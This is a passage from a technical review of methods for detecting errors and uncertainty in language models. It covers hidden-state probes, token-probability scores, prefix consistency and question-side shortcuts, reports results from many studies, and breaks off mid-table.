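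The connection does not hold when several answers are right. Suppose a model considers K possible answers. If p* equals p, the epistemic uncertainty is 0. The least likely answer under p has a probability of at most 1/K, so if p* puts all its probability on that answer, the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. Both cases are possible for every p, so no calculation on the model's answer probabilities alone can distinguish them. The two questions about days of the week are an example with K = 7.

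A detector can avoid this limit by using more than the probabilities, since the text of a question often shows whether several answers are acceptable. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to infer the source of uncertainty from the sampled answers. This can work only if the content of the answers contains information that their probabilities don't. The proof also doesn't cover probes on hidden states, because hidden states depend on the question's wording.

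Tomov and colleagues tested such probes and other measures. They estimated p* by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The table shows how well each measure ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Each range covers six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

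| Measure | Trivia, one right answer | MAQA*, several right answers | AmbigQA*, several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on the question | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe on the question | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

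Every measure got much worse, including iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several right answers. Mutual information, the most consistent measure on trivia, was no better than chance on MAQA*.

But these scores don't show how well the measures predict errors, because a model can differ from p* without ever being wrong. Suppose a model names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time. Both answers are right, and a user who wants one princess doesn't need the model to name them in the same proportions as Wikipedia. Yet the model's epistemic uncertainty is 0.67 ln(0.67/0.99) + 0.33 ln(0.33/0.01) ≈ 0.89, the same value it would get on a trivia question if it gave the right answer only 41% of the time.

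Goloburda and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any valid answer as right. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored each measure by how much accuracy improved when they rejected the answers with the highest uncertainty, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and ideal rejection scores 1.

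All 16 measures did worse on the questions with several right answers. The performance of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and that of the models' stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. One reason is that a model that knows all N equally good answers to a question gives each a probability of 1/N. An uncertainty score of −log p, where p is the answer's probability, is then log N, so it rises with the number of good answers.

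These losses are substantial, but semantic entropy still predicts errors much better than random rejection. Tomov and colleagues' near-chance results therefore seem to come partly from their stricter definition of knowledge. The two studies use different questions and models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition.

Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question, and gave answers that consistently followed one interpretation. Uncertainty scores were lower for these questions than for wrong answers to clear questions. A detector that flags only a wide spread of answers would miss these cases.

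*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives more direct evidence that separating the sources helps. Adding information about a question's ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested, with a best AUROC of 0.904 on trivia. The trained ambiguity predictors needed training questions that people or programs had already labeled as ambiguous or clear, so this information came from outside the spread of answers.

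### Are there really two kinds of uncertainty?

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the definitions of both kinds of uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a learner must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has ruled out every theory except "always yes" and "always no", which it thinks equally likely. If epistemic uncertainty is measured by mutual information, it is at its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the two theories disagree completely. But if it is measured by how many theories remain, it is nearly as low as it can be.

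The mutual information also ranks this learner strangely against one that has learned nothing and considers every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The second learner's total entropy is also ln 2, but the average entropy under its theories is 1/2, so its mutual information is only 0.19. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, criticised both terms of the standard formula, and the idea of adding them, because of inconsistencies like these.

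Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, more data won't remove the error, but a better kind of model will. Kirchhof and colleagues show that some researchers would call this error aleatoric and others wouldn't. They also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimates carried almost the same information.

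In a conversation, the category of uncertainty can depend on what the system can do next. The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. The system can remove this uncertainty by asking which country the user means, but not if it must answer immediately.

One reply is that the near-perfect correlations might show only that current methods fail to separate two real quantities, not that the categories are meaningless. Kirchhof and colleagues answer that the two parts interact even in a simple linear model, where an exact calculation is possible. They still accept that the terms are useful for describing a method's purpose and for choosing training data, provided researchers define them precisely.

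A researcher can also define the categories for one task and ignore the general dispute. Ahdritz and colleagues' label means that a particular large model is sure where a particular small one isn't. Goloburda and colleagues divide uncertainty into missing knowledge, several right answers and ambiguous questions, based on how a system should respond to each. These definitions don't settle what uncertainty is, but researchers can test whether a detector predicts each one.

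In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) suggest replacing these two categories. They argue that researchers use the two words for many different quantities, and that the mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. In their approach, a person first specifies the decision to be made and a loss, which measures how bad each possible mistake would be. The uncertainty is then the loss the person expects from the best decision given their current beliefs. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic loss common in machine learning.

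For the questions about days, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best guess about the obscure birth has an expected loss of 6/7, and looking up the date would reduce it to 0. The expected loss for "Name any day of the week" is already 0, because every day is right. Unlike entropy, the loss takes into account which answers are acceptable.

But this expected loss depends on the model's beliefs, so it is zero when the model is sure of a wrong answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty and actual performance as separate quantities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) combines them by adding a bias term that compares the model with an outside standard. Computing that term requires a source of right answers, which a detector doesn't have in use.

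### Why a wrong sample fits neither category

A single wrong answer can look aleatoric or epistemic depending on when someone asks about it. The model described earlier says "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" once. Before it answers, whether it will be wrong is random to someone who takes the model as given. But the randomness doesn't come from the world, since Australia has only one capital and a better-trained model could name it every time.

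Once the model has written "Sydney", the answer is no longer random. It is wrong, and a reader who isn't sure can look it up. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic, and it is the reader's rather than the model's.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore counts the randomness of sampling as a third source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguous questions and missing knowledge. This describes the error better before an answer is sampled, but it doesn't help detect whether a finished answer is wrong.

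The distribution of answers can help with that if the detector uses more than its entropy. For example, the detector can score each answer by the share of samples that agree with it. In the example with six answers of Canberra, three of Sydney and one of Melbourne, this score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so the within-question AUROC is 1. If six answers are Sydney, three are Canberra and one is Melbourne, the entropy is the same, but the score correctly orders only 3 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the AUROC is 0.14. Without other evidence of which answer is right, a detector can use the distribution only to rank answers by how common they are.

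## Does the signal remain when the question is held fixed?

Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. showed that a probe can pick a right answer out of many, mostly short, answers to the same question. Newer studies make the same comparison on long maths solutions, logic puzzles and programs, where the signal is usually much weaker. It doesn't always vanish, and it tends to be strongest near the end of the answer.

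### Scores from token probabilities

Zhou and colleagues tested four scores that use only the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. A probe on hidden states might do better or worse. Let p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ … ≥ p₁₉ be the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at one position. The scores are

- logit gap: log p₀ − log p₁₉
- self-certainty: −(1/20) Σ log p_j
- negative entropy: Σ p_j log p_j
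- maximum log probability: log p₀

Each score is meant to be higher when the model is more certain of its next token. Zhou and colleagues scored each answer by averaging over all its tokens. They computed the within-question AUROC and the C-index for ranking questions. The table gives the results for the logit gap, with 512 answers per question. The last column covers only questions to which the model gave both right and wrong answers.

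| Model | Within-question AUROC | C-index, all questions | C-index, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 |

On the mixed questions, the average gap between the two targets is small and its interval includes zero. The order is reversed for Gemma 4 26B, but that model's interval also includes zero (−0.28 to 0.17).

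Self-certainty did about as well as the logit gap. Negative entropy and maximum log probability were close to chance within questions, at 0.532 and 0.528. Their C-indices on the mixed questions were higher, at 0.608 and 0.606, and the intervals for both differences exclude zero. So performance can differ more between two scores computed from the same probabilities than between the two targets for a single score.

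All four scores also depend on what kind of text the model writes. In every model, tokens containing digits, mathematical symbols or punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words, as did the later pieces of a word. A solution full of equations can therefore score higher than one with more prose, whether or not it is right. But this accounts for only a little of the weakness. When Zhou and colleagues gave each kind of token equal weight, the logit gap's within-question AUROC rose by about 0.01 to 0.02 for four models and fell slightly for the fifth.

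Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested how well self-certainty separates right from wrong answers to the same question, using five reasoning models and four maths and science benchmarks. The AUROC of self-certainty ranged from 0.32 to 0.66. For Ministral-3-14B it was between 0.32 and 0.41 on all four benchmarks, so that model was usually more certain of its wrong answers than its right ones. An AUROC reliably below 0.5 means that self-certainty does contain information about the answer, but a user would have to know to reverse the score for this model.

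### A probe on the first tokens of reasoning

Joey David reported in 2025 that hidden states from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. David had only one chain of reasoning per problem, so could not compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. Bulut rebuilt the probe using 256 public answers from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 maths problems. Bulut fed the answers back through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states, then trained linear probes at ten points between token 4 and token 512, each using the hidden states of the latest four tokens.

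Bulut ran the within-problem test on all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. The last column of the table is for a separate probe that Bulut trained on centred hidden states.

| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Within-problem AUROC, centred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
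| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

At token 4, the pooled score matches David's, but the within-problem score is at chance, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. These averages give more weight to problems with more wrong answers. Weighting by right–wrong pairs instead gives a within-problem score of 0.515, with an interval that also includes 0.5.

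The pooled score falls almost to chance by token 32. Bulut's explanation is that the first hidden states after the prompt still carry information about the problem, which fades as the model writes.

The result at token 4 is weaker evidence than the results at later points, when the answers have had time to diverge. A hidden state depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so two answers to the same problem that open with the same four tokens get the same score. Reasoning models often open with stock phrases, and if they did so here, many of the pairs are ties that no detector could rank. The centred probe's signal was small at token 32, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588, and slightly smaller after that.

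Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, training on some of its answers and testing on the rest. Three problems stood out at token 4, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In the first two, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first, which a probe could detect from the opening tokens. In the third, the lengths were similar, but when Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76 by chance, so 0.78 is not strong evidence by itself. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers. On the hardest problems, where the model was usually wrong, the probes detected no signal.

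A second test by Bulut used two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Bulut summarised the first 512 tokens of each answer with 15 measures of the token probabilities and hidden states, and added these to the question-only baseline. The AUROC for predicting success rose from 0.828 to 0.853, but the interval for this gain is wide because the test set had only 33 answers to 17 problems. This test is also much weaker evidence than the test on 22 problems because it has one answer per model and problem, and so compares answers to different questions.

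### Programs written for the same problem

Code gives a clearer comparison between positions. Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B write ten programs per problem at temperature 1, and ran tests to see which were correct. They trained the same kind of linear probe on three hidden states: at the last token of the prompt, at the last token of the program, and at the end of a new prompt that asked the model to judge the program. Each probe scored programs in the language it was trained on (Python, C++ or Java) and in the other two.

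| Model and position | Pooled, same language | Within problem, same language | Pooled, new language | Within problem, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end of prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| Qwen, end of program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen, judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| GPT-OSS, end of prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
| GPT-OSS, end of program | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
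| GPT-OSS, judging prompt | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |

The within-problem scores at the end of the prompt should all be exactly 0.5, as for any detector that uses only the question. They range from 0.478 to 0.531, probably because small numerical differences between runs broke ties at random. If so, this range gives a rough idea of the noise in the other within-problem figures.

For Qwen, the pooled scores in the same language are nearly identical at the three positions, but only the probe at the end of the program has a clear within-problem signal. Someone who looked only at pooled scores would conclude that the program added nothing.

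GPT-OSS had a much stronger signal, with 0.781 at the end of the program. This model reasons before it writes code, but most of the evidence must have been in the program rather than in traces of that reasoning. The probe did almost as well on the judging prompt, which contained only the problem and the program.

Much of that evidence was specific to the language. When Campos and colleagues applied the GPT-OSS probes to a new language, the score at the end of the program fell to 0.623. Other detectors' scores also fell. In the main comparison, with the judging prompt, the trained detectors for GPT-OSS had within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78 in the language they were trained on. In a new language, all the detectors that can rank programs had within-problem AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.64 for both models, while their pooled AUROCs stayed between 0.67 and 0.81.

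### A logic task where an early probe succeeds

Kirin found a within-question signal much earlier than Bulut did. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it passes each token through the same layers four times. It solved synthetic logic puzzles. In one puzzle, the premises are that it is not raining and that it is raining if the valve is not closed, and the model has to decide whether "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown.

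The main test used 1,164 puzzles with four sampled answers each. The probe again used the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, and the test included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same held-out puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. A baseline that used the model's token probabilities and features of the question scored the right answer higher 52% of the time. Kirin later used every puzzle, scoring each answer with a probe that had not been trained on that puzzle, and the success rate was 71% over 237 pairs. On an earlier set of 599 puzzles, it was 68%.

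The sample is small, but together these results make pure luck an unlikely explanation. However, the probe may mostly detect answers that will reach a conclusion early. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. A rule that always preferred the slower answer would beat the probe by getting 78% of all pairs right, although nobody could apply it after only 48 tokens. The quicker wrong answers resemble those in Bulut's two problems where the wrong answers skipped the reasoning.

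A classifier using only word frequencies from the same text did as well as the probe, ranking 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, ranked 72% correctly. On the earlier set of puzzles, the probe beat DeBERTa by about 10 percentage points, so the hidden states may sometimes make the signal easier to find.

In principle, a detector can't get more information about an unfinished answer from hidden states than from the text. The model computes them from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the later tokens depend on random draws that haven't happened yet. Someone with the same text and a copy of the model could reproduce every hidden state. A probe's advantage is that the model has already done much of the work of interpreting the text.

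Kirin's result did not clearly carry over to other settings. The probe chose the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs of answers to school maths problems (interval 45% to 61%). On an earlier version of the same model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it chose the right answer in 57% of 102 pairs of puzzle answers (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance, which is 50%, but are wide enough to be consistent with a moderate effect.

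### Probes on complete chains of reasoning

Some of the highest scores come from probes with access to the whole answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A linear probe detected wrong chains of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, 0.20 higher than detection from surface features of the text. The AUROC was already 0.79 at the first step of reasoning, before any error appeared in the text.

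Differences in problem difficulty could explain the 0.79 for the first step, so it isn't clear evidence that the model detects its own mistakes early. Bulut points out that Yuan and colleagues compared answers to the same problem only for complete chains. Even there, some of the differences were small. Bulut cites one effect size of d = 0.13, meaning the average scores of right and wrong answers were only 0.13 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(0.13/√2), or about 0.54, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is at the low end of the effects, so the study does support a within-problem signal, but that signal can't be relied on to be nearly as strong as the 0.95 suggests.

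Yuan and colleagues also tried to fix errors by copying hidden states from right chains into wrong ones, but the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. This limits what an engineer can do with the signal, but a detector doesn't need to repair answers.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack when a line of search fails. They used probes throughout its chain of reasoning to predict whether the final expression would be right. The probes were above chance early in the chain and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 at the end.

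This rise doesn't show how much the probes depend on the problem, because the scores mix different problems. It may also reflect progress visible in the text. By the end of a successful chain, the model has usually written a line of arithmetic that equals the target, followed by the word "SUCCESS", and a probe could detect either.

### Regenerating the end of an answer

Another way to test a particular answer is to check whether the model reaches it again from partway through its reasoning. Iwase and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning after 75% of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. They call this signal prefix consistency, and it needs no hidden states or token probabilities. They sampled 128 answers per problem from four of their models and 64 from the fifth.

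Let r_C be the probability that a right answer comes back and r_W the probability that a wrong one does. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad problems, r_C was 66.0% and r_W was 22.3%. With one new ending, the score is either yes or no, so its AUROC is ½ + ½(r_C − r_W), or 0.72 here. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The within-question AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and was the highest of the tested signals in 15 of the 20. For P(True), the within-question AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.72.

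An obvious objection is that this may only measure how common an answer is. If a model gives one answer most of the time, that answer is likely to come back even if the model starts again from scratch. Iwase and colleagues prove a result that helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability π. Majority voting over many samples finds the right answer only if π > ½. Voting weighted by prefix consistency finds it whenever

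π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

If the model restarted from scratch, r_C would be π and r_W would be 1 − π, and the condition would again be π > ½. So any improvement on majority voting must come from the reasoning the model keeps. With rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, the threshold for π would be about 0.25.

The evidence is less clear for real problems, which have more than two possible answers. Iwase and colleagues found that right answers came back more often even on problems the model got right less than half the time. But if the right answer has a probability of 40% and each of many wrong answers has 5%, the right one would also come back more often if the model started from scratch. The most direct check would be to compare prefix consistency with the share of other samples that agree with an answer, but they did not include that score when they compared AUROCs. Their voting results suggest that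 the kept reasoning does add information. Weighting votes by prefix consistency achieved 99% of majority voting's gain over a single answer, with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

### Where in an answer each signal appears

These results could be consistent if information about the question is available from the start, while information about the particular answer accumulates towards the end. Zhou and colleagues provide the best direct test because they varied which tokens they scored but kept the answers, labels and score the same. The table shows averages for the logit gap across the five models and three tests.

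| Tokens scored | Within-question AUROC | C-index, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| All | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Scoring only the first 1,000 tokens of each answer ranks questions almost as well as scoring the full answer, but is useless for ranking answers to the same question. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens works for ranking both questions and answers to the same question. When Zhou and colleagues scored only the final 5% of each answer, the within-question AUROC rose to 0.651.

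Removing the tokens that state the final answer left the AUROC at 0.628, so the late signal doesn't come only from those tokens. The signal grew within the summary that models write after reasoning, from an AUROC of 0.537 in the first quarter to 0.621 in the last. The pattern varies between models. Using only the last 1,000 tokens instead of all of them raised the AUROC from 0.529 to 0.584 for GPT-OSS-20B but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.533 for Gemma 4 26B.

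The data from Iwase and colleagues are consistent with this. One of their scores, DeepConf tail, is similar to self-certainty but covers only the end of the answer. It had a higher within-question AUROC than self-certainty in 18 of the 20 combinations. For code, Campos and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the program also did better than those at the end of the prompt.

Pre-generation probes can estimate a question's difficulty before the model generates its first token, but the logit gap needs several hundred tokens. Its C-index rose from 0.578 after 100 tokens to 0.691 after 500.

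Part of the pattern follows from how sampling works. Let r_t be the probability that an answer will turn out right, given the question and the answer's first t tokens. Before the model writes anything, r_t equals the model's accuracy on the question, r(q), for every answer. At the end it is 1 or 0. For a fixed question, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = Var(r_t) + E[r_t(1 − r_t)].

The first term is the variation that the first t tokens account for. It starts at zero and can't fall as t grows, because a longer opening contains the shorter one. The second term depends on draws that the model hasn't made yet, so no detector can predict it.

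This limits how well an early detector can do. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and that after some number of tokens half of its answers have r_t = 0.6 and half have r_t = 0.4. The best possible detector scores the first group higher, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0.6² + ½ × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. With 0.9 and 0.1 it would be 0.90, the same as for the easy and hard questions in the earlier example. Here the detector predicts how often answers with a given opening turn out wrong, just as it predicted how often the model got each question wrong in that example. An early within-question AUROC of 0.55 might therefore come from a poor detector, or from a good one scoring answers that could still easily turn out right or wrong.

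Prefix consistency gives a rough estimate of how open the outcome is. When an answer is right, the chance that a new ending is also right is r_C, and for a single question r_C = E[r_t²]/r(q). The share of the within-question variance that the first t tokens account for is then

(r_C − r(q)) / (1 − r(q)).

GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 34% accuracy on the science olympiad problems. For a problem with that accuracy and an r_C of 66%, the share is 0.32/0.66, or about half. So even three quarters of the way through, about half the variation might still depend on how the model finishes. This is only an illustration, because both rates are averages over problems that differ a lot.

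Bulut measured unfinished answers more directly, by cutting the reasoning of the two small models at many points and having them continue. At 148 points, the first four continuations included both successes and failures. After four more continuations from each, 55 points had three to five successes in eight. Some failures may have run out of tokens, since each continuation was limited to 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. Even so, many of these chains of reasoning seem to have had no settled outcome when Bulut cut them.

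On this account, the early successes are cases where the first few tokens strongly affect whether the answer is correct. A model that skips its reasoning, or rushes a short proof, has already lowered its chances of answering correctly. Kirin's answers were at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens were more than a tenth of any answer. Bulut's answers were much longer, and 94% of those in the analysis continued past token 512.

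### Differences that the studies do not separate

Position alone doesn't explain how well a probe separates right from wrong answers to the same problem. Campos and colleagues probed Qwen and GPT-OSS at the end of the program on similar problems, yet the within-problem AUROC was 0.620 for Qwen and 0.781 for GPT-OSS. Testing the GPT-OSS probe on a different language from the one it was trained on removed more than half of its advantage over chance, so the match between training and test data matters too.

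Kirin's and Bulut's early probes differ in the model, the task, the length of the answers and the way the probe was built. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens, while Bulut used only the latest four tokens, which may discard a signal spread over earlier ones. Kirin's further tests change fewer things at once. Moving from logic to school maths lowered the success rate from 71% to 53%, but that test used 96 tokens and the model rarely made mistakes. Moving to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on the same puzzles lowered it by about 15 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 27. That test stopped at 32 tokens, when most of the answers Kirin checked were still extending the list of options instead of reasoning.

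Token count is also a crude measure of how far a model has got. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the step at which a model had internally settled on an answer with the step at which the answer appeared in its text, and found that the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven benchmarks. A probe placed just before the stated answer may therefore sometimes be predicting an outcome and sometimes be checking an answer the model has already settled on.

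To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary one thing at a time with the same model. They could sample at least 100 responses to each of several hundred questions in maths, logic, code and trivia, and save the hidden states at the end of the prompt, at fixed fractions of the response, just before the final answer first appears, and at the end of the response. At each position, they would train an ordinary probe, a centred probe and a text classifier on the same responses. They would also have the model finish some of the partial responses at least 20 times each, to estimate r_t and so the highest AUROC any detector could reach at each position.

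If position is the main cause, the same probe on the same questions should improve along with that ceiling. If training is the cause, the centred probe should beat the ordinary one at the same position. If tasks still differ when their ceilings are equal, that would mean errors are easier to recognise in some kinds of text than in others. Comparing only pairs of answers that are similar in length and reach their conclusions at similar points would show how much of the signal comes from rushing.

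Part of this experiment can be done without generating new answers. The public data that Bulut used contain complete solutions, so anyone could run the same ordinary and centred probes on the last tokens of the answers to the same 22 problems.

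## Is the question-level signal the model's own ignorance or general difficulty?

A probe on the question alone can predict many of a model's errors, but this doesn't show that the hidden states reveal missing knowledge. The probe may be picking up general difficulty, which another model or a person could also detect. It may even have learned a quirk of the test set, such as yes-or-no questions being easier than others.

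In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the hidden states of two models to predict, before a model answered, whether it would answer a question correctly on all three attempts. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 on school maths problems to 0.94 on MMBench, a set of questions about images. They describe what the network predicts as difficulty perceived by the model. But they did not compare it with a network trained on a different model's hidden states, so it could be predicting difficulty that is the same for every model.

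Researchers can check for cues in the wording with a baseline that uses only the question's text. They can check for general difficulty by training a probe on another model's hidden states to predict the same errors. If the detector being tested outperforms both, that is the best evidence that its signal is specific to the model.

### Cues in the wording

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, by Seo, Lee and Yeo, describes several cues that let a probe predict errors without any information about the model. One example comes from ParaRel, a set of factual questions that includes "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?" The only accepted answer is physics, although Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can learn that models often fail questions about fields of work. The form of a question is also a cue. On the question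 set Mintaka, Llama 3 8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

To estimate the combined effect of such cues, Seo, Lee and Yeo compute what they call the Approximate Question-side Effect:

1. Turn each question into a vector with sBERT, a text-embedding model. It has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store much factual knowledge.
2. Train a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC is the Approximate Question-side Effect.
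3. Train a classifier on Llama's hidden states, and subtract the first AUROC from the second. They attribute the difference to information about the model.

The text-only AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on all six question sets. The questions were then changed so that the test set covered different subjects from the training set. The Mintaka rows leave out yes-or-no and numerical questions, and Explain asks for long descriptions.

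| Test questions | Text only | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, same subjects | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, a predictor that uses only the text achieves 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. Both scores fall sharply on new subjects, which means that much of the 0.888 score came from cues that don't transfer.

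Seo, Lee and Yeo also argue that information about the model matters more when the cues are weaker. The difference doubles on ParaRel, but it barely changes on Mintaka and falls by more than half on Explain. Subtracting AUROCs is also misleading, because they aren't additive. By the earlier calculation for independent signals, the extra signal in the hidden states on ParaRel would need an AUROC of about 0.78 on familiar subjects and 0.69 on new ones, so it is weaker on new subjects even though the difference is larger.

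The text-only score isn't a pure measure of general difficulty either. The classifier learns from Llama's own results, so if Llama is weak on history, the classifier can learn that Llama-specific weakness too. sBERT is also small, so it will miss kinds of difficulty that a larger model could recognise from the same words.

### Controlling for the training cutoff

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, by Vladimir Kazei, weakens another cue, the date a question mentions, by including obscure questions about the period before the model's training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions about that period, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the questions about later events.

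With these questions included, Qwen's hidden states added little. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points above the best baseline on all questions and 3.0 points above on those from the earlier period, but 2.5 points below on the obscure questions. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so none of these differences is clear. The baseline was hard to beat because its inputs included which of the three groups each question belonged to.

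On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the same probing method beat the baseline by about 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. The Llama probe also kept about 81% of its lead over guessing when Kazei moved it between three question sets without retraining. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei finds no similar step in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. This training might have strengthened the signal, but the models differ in many other ways.

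A lead of 25 points rules out an explanation based only on the words and features in the baseline, but fame could still explain it. A classifier that counts words can't identify which of two singers is better known, whereas many language models could.

### Difficulty as people rate it

Hidden states contain a great deal of information about general difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings. For problems from a US school maths competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings based on contestants' results. For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the best correlation was 0.58 with ratings based on language models' results.

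This comparison changes the problems as well as the source of the ratings. The GSM8K ratings also come from many language models, so they don't measure how hard the problems are for the probed model in particular. Lugoloobi and colleagues made a better comparison in 2026 by using the competition problems to test probes for both human difficulty and the model's own success rate. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate.

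Some of this gap is due to noise in the model's success rate, which comes from only a few sampled answers, whereas many contestants attempt each competition problem.

A probe trained on a model's errors could do fairly well by using only the signal for human difficulty. But such probes must also use something else, because as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the probe's predictions of the model's success became less closely related to the human difficulty ratings. Lugoloobi and Russell saw a similar separation while training a small Qwen maths model by reinforcement learning. As the model improved, human difficulty became easier to decode, while the ratings based on language models became harder to decode.

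### Using one model to predict another's errors

If difficulty is general, one model should predict another's errors about as well as its own. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict each other's success on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. These predictors are whole models that read text, and in the version below they saw only the question.

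| Model making the prediction | Model answering | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
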